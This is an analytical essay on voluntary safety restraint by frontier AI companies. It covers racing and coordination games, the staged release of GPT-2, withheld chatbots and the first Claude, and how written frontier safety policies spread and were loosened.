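# Unilateral safety actions by frontier AI companies, and what they show about coordination

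## What a company's own restraint can and cannot show about coordination

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies are not far behind. Since 2019, several developers have kept finished models from the public, delayed training runs and published rules for their own conduct, all for safety and without any law requiring it. People disagree about what this means for the industry as a whole. One reading is that a company able to restrain itself could also join others in restraint. A less charitable reading is that the steps required little sacrifice, brought good publicity or helped avoid regulation, and that the companies would drop them as soon as they started to harm the business.

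Unilateral safety actions would hurt a company because of competition. In *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* (2026), the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) gave the example of a company that delays a release by three months for safety checks while a rival releases its next model a week later. The company that waits loses software developers, business customers and investors' confidence. Competitive positions also change fast. According to the same article, OpenAI's revenue was about three times Anthropic's in 2025, but Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies petitioned the US government for help in building the means to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the situation as the classic case in which everyone would be safer going slower but no one can risk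 going first. That diagnosis is important, but it may or may not be right.

### Acting alone, alongside others, and together

A unilateral safety action is a step a developer takes for safety without being required to by law or by an agreement with rivals. Matching occurs when a rival then takes the same or a comparable step.

Developers may also show parallel restraint, in which several hold back in similar ways without an agreement. In August 2026 the technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, likened the leading labs to racing drivers slowing down under a yellow flag, but without a formal agreement to do so. A month later the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development in the space of nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They made these statements in parallel and had not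 signed an agreement.

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if others do, or until others stop. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield quote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), was close to one. In it, the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that got close to artificial general intelligence first. Many developers now have a frontier safety policy, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each requires. A competitor clause loosens such a policy by letting the company relax its safeguards if rivals do not keep comparable ones.

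Developers coordinate when they choose their conduct in light of each other's, through agreement or shared expectation. Coordination can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from parallel restraint. If three companies each delay a model in the same month, they may be coordinating by watching one another, or they may be reacting separately to a chip shortage or an accident that frightened all three.

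### One game with two endings

Suppose two developers can each be careful or race. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race, while a developer that is careful alone gets 0. The payoff from racing against a careful rival is still unspecified, and it determines what kind of game this is.

| A developer's own payoff | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2 in the assurance game | 1 |

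Suppose a developer that races against a careful rival gets 4. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Being more confident that the rival will be careful doesn't change the result. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, the expected payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from racing, so racing is always better by exactly 1.

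Now suppose racing against a careful rival yields only 2, perhaps because customers shun a reckless company's product, or because the winner of a reckless race has to live with the result. A company now does better to take care if its rival does (3 against 2), but still does better to race if its rival races (1 against 0). If *p* is the probability that the rival takes care, care gives an expected payoff of 3*p* and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above 50%. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show it too. Which of the two games the companies are in depends only on the order of the payoffs, but the 50% threshold depends on the particular numbers.

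One developer can move first, publicly and at its own expense, for example by withholding a model it could have sold. In the assurance game, this can change the outcome. A rival that had put the chance of care at 40% would have raced, because racing had an expected payoff of 1.4 and care 1.2. If the first move raises that estimate to 60%, care gives 1.8 and racing 1.6, so the rival does better to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same move achieves nothing, because even a rival certain that the first developer will be careful gets 4 by racing and 3 by following. The first mover ends with 0, less whatever it lost by moving first. Moving first is risky even in the assurance game. A developer that loses half a point by doing so can expect to do better than under mutual racing only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to follow.

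The expense matters because anyone can announce good intentions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the problems with such signals, meaning how easily a company can send one without doing what it implies. But expense screens out fewer insincere developers than it seems to. An insincere developer, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, gains 3 by lulling its rival into care (4 instead of 1), while a sincere one, with the payoffs of the assurance game, gains only 2 (3 instead of 1). The insincere developer would therefore bear any one-off expense that the sincere one would. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise this worry about states: if the prize is large enough, an aggressive state will bear the expense of looking peaceful and bide its time.

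A penalty that falls only on a developer that breaks its word works better. If racing after a promise of care brings a penalty of more than 1, the payoff of 4 drops below 3 and the promise becomes worth keeping. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "tying hands", which usually means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to abandon. The brief distinguishes it from sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, instalment costs, which fall due later, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once and can recoup over time. But a penalty binds only the company that accepts it, and the rival can still get 4 by racing. To get out of a prisoner's dilemma, both sides have to tie their hands, and each has to be able to see that the other has done so.

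Repeated play can also sustain restraint. Suppose the two developers meet repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other races, then races in every later round. Racing now gains a developer 1 in the current round and loses it 2 in every later one. Restraint holds if each developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one, even though each round taken alone is a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. But restraint depends on each developer noticing when the other races. If a developer can race for two rounds before its rival notices, the next round has to be worth about 58% of the present one instead of 33%.

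### Which game the developers are in

The literature disagrees about which game describes AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, the same companies could be in a stag hunt over testing and a prisoner's dilemma over speed, and success in coordinating on testing would tell us little about whether they could coordinate on speed. There is a similar dispute about rivalry between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the argument that countries should race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since racing raises the risks and makes the opponent more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who call the contest a trust dilemma because they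 think a race makes great-power war and loss of control so much more likely that mutual restraint is the only sound course.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from a full pause to a full-speed race. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely the further above the threshold that firm is. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles, racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up). When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels both are, which resembles the assurance game. When the danger is high, only pacing is. The firms in the model care only about their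 own profits, and any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier to sustain.

If the danger is high enough, a firm restrains itself out of self-interest, whether or not it trusts its rival, so its restraint is not a sign of mutual confidence. A single bad accident can change how much danger the firms see, and therefore their incentives, without making any company more trustworthy.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model what one developer can achieve alone. Three labs each spend half their computing power on research that makes models more capable, which is assumed, following a published scenario, to carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab cuts this research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share of computing power spent on it only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule holding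 all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%, so the lone lab achieves 27% of the reduction the rule would. A voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would not hold in this model, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and improves its odds of winning the market. The numbers describe a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of the real risk. They illustrate that whether one company's restraint reduces risk is a separate question from whether companies can coordinate, since restraint could cut the risk appreciably even where coordination is hopeless.

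### How far one act should move an estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that frontier developers could agree on safety limits and keep to them, and then learns of an act of restraint. How much they should change their estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that act if coordination is feasible divided by its probability if coordination is not feasible. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. All the probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.

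Suppose a company signs a statement of principles, and that this was 80% likely if coordination is feasible and 70% likely if not, since such statements are good publicity either way. The likelihood ratio is 8 to 7, so prior odds of 3 to 7 become 24 to 49, and the estimated probability that coordination is feasible rises from 30% to about 33%.

Suppose instead that a company gives up something valuable and its rivals do the same, and that this was 40% likely if coordination is feasible and 10% likely if not. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 12 to 7 and the estimate rises to about 63%. Even if coordination is feasible, this act was much less likely than the signature. It raises the estimate because it was even less likely if coordination is not feasible.

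More than ten acts involving little sacrifice would be needed to move the estimate as far as one substantial sacrifice that rivals match. Even that assumes the smaller acts are independent of each other, which they seldom are, because companies copy one another's statements and address them to the same governments. The estimate should also fall if years pass without a substantial sacrifice that rivals match. That outcome is 60% likely in the favourable world and 90% likely in the other, so the estimated probability of the favourable world should fall from 30% to about 22%.

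A safety action can look expensive and still be weak evidence that a company is willing to lose money for safety. A company that withholds a model appears to forgo a great deal of revenue, but if it lacked the chips to serve the model to the public, it would have withheld the model anyway. When an action does lose a company money and no rival follows, it is decent evidence that the company's managers are willing to lose money for safety, which is one of the things coordination needs. It doesn't show whether rivals would ever do the same, because they may not have followed due to a prisoner's dilemma or only because they are unconvinced that the action is needed.

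### What makes the problem easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield studied this kind of problem in a 2019 paper. They argue that when the largest reward goes to whoever arrives first, a company that cuts its safety work gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. They think drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom in this way because regulation, liability and the market have made safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them. These forces looked weaker to them in AI. Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they concede that this may be false.

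They identify five factors that favour cooperation. A shorter companion piece, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), adds examples, mostly from other industries. Each factor corresponds to a number in the assurance game above, and the last column of the table shows how confident a developer must then be that its rival will be careful.

| Factor | Meaning | Example | Change in the game | Confidence needed |
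|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful | Openness about spending on safety | *p* rises, payoffs stay the same | 50% |
| Shared upside | Joint care brings a larger gain | Early safety norms that prevent failures and misuse | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | EU limits on lead in solder, which kept makers who ignored them out of the market | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
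| Low advantage | Racing against a careful rival gains less | USB plugs, where a maker who departs from the standard fits few devices | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Joint racing hurts everyone more | The nuclear industry's own inspection body, founded after the Three Mile Island accident | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

Changes of this size have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Trust helps only if the temptation payoff falls from 4 to below 3 or the reward for joint care rises above 4. This is why Askell and colleagues regard the stag hunt as the easier problem.

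When a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival also has more reason to reciprocate, and distrust spreads the same way. The paper therefore recommends correcting mistaken beliefs about how far interests conflict, doing research jointly, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that keep high standards. It acknowledges that it treats care and racing as clearly distinct acts, a simplification that matters a great deal for real cases. A real company can invest a little less in safety each quarter, and its rivals may never be sure whether it has broken an understanding.

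### What full coordination would look like

The most explicit design for coordination among developers is the five-step proposal in *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests stops training and releasing it, and pauses work on similar models.
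3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

A single company can test, stop, investigate, and set its own threshold for starting again, but it cannot make other companies pause. A case of unilateral restraint can therefore include every other step without giving any evidence about whether other companies can be made to pause.

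Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to get companies to follow the scheme: public pressure alone, a contract among the developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and law. They rank public pressure last, since only reputation and whistleblowers would enforce it. A contract would bind companies more firmly, but a company could still break it and pay the penalty. They think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and they eventually want the law to require the scheme. They also note that companies might abuse it. A leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a lagging one might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

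The obstacle they stress most is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict competition by agreement. They suggest, among other things, that developers commit to pausing independently, without discussing it with each other. The legally safest form of coordination therefore looks from outside like parallel restraint, so the lack of a signed agreement is only weak evidence that the companies are ignoring one another.

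### Five questions for every case

The first thing to establish about any act of restraint is what the company gave up in revenue, time and lead over rivals, and what it would lose by going back on its word. A company can recover quickly from a delayed launch, but the losses from a public promise with a penalty attached continue.

The next question is matching, or whether rivals took a comparable step and did so because of the earlier one. A rival that slows down is not always reciprocating. In Gan's model, two labs slow down because one competitor's restraint has changed their own odds of winning. If the prize were smaller, modest restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

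How long a company's restraint has lasted matters because restraint can fail as circumstances change. Patell and Guest describe two ways this can happen to a state, and both apply readily to companies. The stakes may grow until the consequences of breaking a promise seem trivial by comparison, or the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds. If a company has shown restraint only while it had little to lose by doing so, that restraint has not yet faced either test.

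Coordination also depends partly on whether outsiders can check that a company is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. A company's own report that it has paused gives its rivals little evidence that it has done so. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access much like an employee's, could give them more.

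The last question is whether the company would have held the model back even if it had expected all its rivals to race. It would have if its reason was a lack of chips to run the model, pressure from a government, a product that was not ready, or danger to the company itself from a release. Holding back for any of these reasons can look just like restraint for the common good.

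## GPT-2 in 2019 and other models held back before ChatGPT

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages. It released the paper, a much smaller version of the model and some code for generating text with it. AI researchers usually released their models along with the scientific paper. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right.

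In May, OpenAI settled on what it called staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions and leave time between them to see what people did with each. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | The full model might be misused |
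| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Monitoring had found benefits and no attempts at misuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | The last step made the text only slightly more convincing |

Four outside research groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release, after signing agreements not to pass the model on. OpenAI reported in August that in one test by a group at Cornell, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four extremist positions. A group at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the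 model's text. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought the detector was too unreliable to use alone. After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Cornell also had people score the text's credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final difference as a reason to publish the full model. The 774-million version, released in August, had raised the score more than three times as much as the full model did in November, so by this measure OpenAI was withholding very little by the end.

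### Two replications

Staged release could delay misuse only until someone else published an equivalent model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had made a copy of the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that the work had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied most of the computing power free under a programme for researchers. Leahy valued that computing power at about $43,000 in an interview for Shevlane's thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*.

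Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 spoke to Leahy, but he still leaned towards publishing his copy of the model. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then granted that publishing it would do little harm, but argued that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built something truly dangerous. That persuaded Leahy, who kept the copy private. This was an easy concession because, as the online discussion *The Hacker Learns to Trust* points out, the copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published.

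Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its half-size version. Their copy performed slightly worse than the original on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that training cost about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, yet two students with no experience of language modelling had just done it. They also thought that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from other models, so defenders needed access to them.

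The students had in fact used about $500,000 worth of free Google computing over ten training runs, most of it wasted. But Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept malicious actors from getting a comparable model for about four to seven months.

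### Who followed OpenAI, and why

Several groups limited what they released. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open research, wrote that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a version the size of one OpenAI had already released. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest version of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, from the public but shared it with more than 30 research teams that applied.

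These groups were matching OpenAI, but few seem to have done so because they thought the models were dangerous. AI21 considered the fear of fake news exaggerated and cited respect for colleagues. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that overtaking OpenAI would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that locking up research models could make the threat worse. He reasoned that a serious adversary could build something bigger, since training the largest Grover cost only $35,000, and that defenders would have nothing to study if models were withheld. Zellers still held Grover back at first to avoid annoying researchers who disagreed, and published it in September, when other large models were already public.

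So a developer can change what others do even without persuading them of the risk, because they may follow out of courtesy and fear of bad press. But these groups gave up very little, since they usually just delayed a free release by a few months.

Companies were less cooperative where they had something to sell. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and kept it private, which a senior OpenAI employee attributed to worry about publicity. But Nvidia published the training code, which made it much easier for anyone with enough Nvidia chips to build a similar model. Google's cloud computing team helped Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce. Gokaslan thought the team wanted to show off what Google's chips could do, and said it had asked the Brown students to publish quietly. Elsewhere in Google, researchers were withholding a chatbot on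 safety grounds.

Staged release also needed every capable group to hold back, since one publication was enough to defeat it. If each group independently held back with 90% probability, a figure chosen only for illustration, three groups would all hold back 73% of the time, and twenty groups 12% of the time. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and many more were capable of it. The failure of the delay is therefore weak evidence about models that only a few companies can afford to train. But the number of capable groups grows as training gets cheaper. According to Willison (2026), matching GPT-2 cost about $73 by January 2026, against $43,000 originally.

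### Google's chatbots and the first Claude

In January 2020, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena. They declined to offer a public demo because of unsolved safety and bias problems, but wrote that they might release the model to researchers in the coming months. Its developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to share the chatbot, later renamed LaMDA, with outside researchers, add it to Google Assistant and launch a public demo. Executives blocked all three, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, Business Insider reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Both developers eventually quit, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

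Google had other reasons to wait. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, blamed public relations concerns and the memory of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it posted racist messages. Google also had its search business to protect. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, observed that a chatbot that simply answers questions gives people less reason to go to Google and click around the web.

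Anthropic also held back a model, though the main evidence for this is the company's own account. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

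OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting in December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, still defended caution. They cited the company's size and the "reputational risk" of a chatbot that gave convincing but wrong answers, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. In January, Google told employees to speed up work on a competitor. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, it announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. Anthropic released Claude in March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

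LaMDA probably didn't become much safer in those ten weeks, but Google's incentives had changed, as TheWrap described at the time. Google now risked losing the market if it waited, and a release would be less embarrassing because ChatGPT was drawing the criticism and leading people to expect mistakes. Concern for its reputation had restrained Google only while no well-known competitor had a flawed chatbot on the market.

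Google and Anthropic both held back while their rivals did, and released once a rival had. A developer in an assurance game would behave this way, which is mildly encouraging for coordination. But so would a company that had no idea how popular chatbots would be. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company had invested too little and had been too scared to show people chatbots that say dumb things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called his company's delay commercially expensive.

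### The five questions

| | GPT-2 | Google's chatbots | First Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it cost? | No sales, some goodwill among researchers | Two leading researchers and perhaps an early lead | A chance to reach the market first |
| Did rivals match it? | Several did, for a few months | No evidence that anyone did because of Google | No evidence |
| How long did it last? | Nine months | About three years | About a year |
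| Could outsiders check? | Partly | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Probably, since OpenAI expected Google not to follow | Probably, for commercial reasons | Unclear |

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude looks like the strongest example of a costly decision, because a young company gave up an early product that it could have sold. It is weaker evidence about coordination. Few people outside Anthropic knew about the decision, so it could not have reassured a competitor, and OpenAI could hardly have reciprocated. Google's decisions are weak evidence for the same reason. The company was so quiet about them that Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind several withheld models.

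OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was easier to check because anyone could see whether the company had posted the full model, although only OpenAI and its partners could test the claim that it was dangerous. The decision also did not depend on rivals' restraint. Before the announcement, OpenAI staff had read a Google blog post about generating long, realistic articles. The senior employee told Shevlane that they expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to shape the discussion first.

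### Publicity or practice

That wish to get in first also supports the less flattering interpretation. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers dismissed the whole episode as a publicity stunt. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an existing design, and on one standard test it beat the previous record only narrowly, scoring 17.48 against 18.3 (lower is better). Journalists tried the full model before most researchers could. The evidence OpenAI collected also largely supported the critics' view of the danger.

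Shevlane points out that any company that calls its model newly dangerous will look as if it is boasting, because it is also saying that the model is newly capable. University researchers also already resented the attention that corporate laboratories received. People would therefore have suspected OpenAI of boasting even if it had been entirely sincere, so their suspicion is poor evidence that it was insincere.

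OpenAI defended the decision by saying that the field needed practice. Clark told MIT Technology Review that a community hoping to build artificial general intelligence would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, and that norms had to start changing while this still seemed like a joke to be ready five years later. On this view, the practice was useful even though GPT-2 was harmless. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but that it set a precedent.

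A practice run can also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the GPT-2 decision in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, highlights the essay's comparison with financial trading, where someone can correctly predict what will happen but get the timing badly wrong.

The precedent had a mixed record. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Better evidence for the practice argument is that three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic, which held back the first Claude and in 2026 restricted access to a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. But they may have believed in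 withholding models even without that practice. OpenAI had the same practice, and it still launched ChatGPT, which ended its rivals' restraint.

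## Written safety policies: how they spread from company to company and how they were loosened

Before 2023, developers decided case by case whether to hold back a model, and outsiders could not predict what they would do with the next model. In autumn 2023, companies began publishing frontier safety policies to set their rules in advance. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined such a policy as one stating how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

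### How a policy works: one biological threshold

A policy sets a capability threshold, a way to test whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards required if it has. In 2025, for example, a model crossed Anthropic's weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain biological or similar weapons and use them (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

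*All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of three companies' policies, describes how Anthropic tested whether a model had reached the threshold. Staff first checked whether the model was notably more capable than earlier ones, meaning that it showed a fourfold gain on a measure of effective computing power or that six months of smaller improvements had built up. If so, they worked out how an attacker might use the model and tried it on relevant tasks. They included versions without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, since a thief could remove that training. For one model in early 2025, Anthropic also studied how much access to it helped novices. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, the company had to treat it as above.

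Crossing the threshold triggered a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). To guard against misuse, separate AI models called classifiers screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones, though vetted users such as biologists can get exemptions. The other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of its employees, counting security and related work. The company was supposed to delay the release if the safeguards were not ready.

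Every step leaves room for judgement, starting with the choice of baseline for measuring how much the model helps. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. A fixed date is useful when companies compete. With today's tools as the baseline, every rival model released without safeguards would reduce the extra help OpenAI's model seemed to give, and might put it back under the threshold without any change in its abilities. Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, Meta's model would not meet the threshold if a rival's model already gave the same help.

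### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, two months after leading developers had made broader voluntary pledges at the White House. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later.

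METR compared three written safety policies in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. The twelve came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The total was still twelve in early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog.

The other eight signatories were missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. Some may have published safety documents that METR did not count. But the eight include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the best-known European developer, so the practice had spread mainly among American companies. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the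 final version, and finished it in August.

The policies also differed in what they covered. Cohere's concentrated on everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory output. METR checked the policies for capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Of the twenty companies that had promised in Seoul to stop if necessary, only six had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even among these, *All the labs AI safety plans* notes that Google DeepMind wrote only that it might put a model on hold.

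When Anthropic (2026) announced a later version of its policy, it credited its own example with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. The company calls this a "race to the top". Its chief executive describes one way this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

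That account comes from an interested party, and there were other pressures. METR had been discussing the idea with several parties before anyone published a policy. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies ahead of its summit in November 2023. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in early February 2025, as the Paris deadline arrived, which suggests that the deadline influenced them more than Anthropic's example from seventeen months earlier. Other companies probably copied Anthropic's model, but much of their reason for doing so came from governments.

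Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and the European Union have related rules. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and its original policy remains voluntary.

### The first costly test, in 2025

A safety policy requires little of a company until one of its models reaches a threshold in the policy. Between May and August 2025, three companies released models that had reached, or might have reached, such a threshold. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May with the release of Claude Opus 4. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having reached the "High" level for biological and chemical risk. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep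 Think with extra safeguards on 1 August, after the model set off an early warning in tests of whether it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

None of the companies had shown that its model was dangerous. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model was, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence, and Google's early warning was designed to trigger before a model reached the actual threshold. All three chose caution despite the drawbacks, and their policies deserve some credit for that. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers because staff treated the safeguards as a requirement for launching a model.

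However, Anthropic later described the costs to its operations as reasonable. Each company released its product with the safeguards switched on, so none had to give up a product or let a rival get ahead. Anthropic also made compliance a little easier on 14 May, eight days before the activation, by changing its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is sensible, but a rule binds a company only weakly if the company can amend it the week before it applies.

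The timing suggests that OpenAI and Google were responding to test results similar to Anthropic's rather than matching Anthropic. OpenAI released its deep research system in February 2025, three months before Anthropic acted, and reported that without safeguards the system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The companies' models were about equally capable, their thresholds described help to people without much expertise, and OpenAI's own policy already required safeguards at that level. OpenAI would probably have activated them in 2025 even if Anthropic had done nothing.

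Anthropic's example may still have affected the decision, because the results were ambiguous enough to justify waiting for better evidence. Waiting is harder to defend to employees and the press once a competitor has acted on a similar result. Public evidence doesn't show how much of the decision came from this pressure and how much from the companies' own caution.

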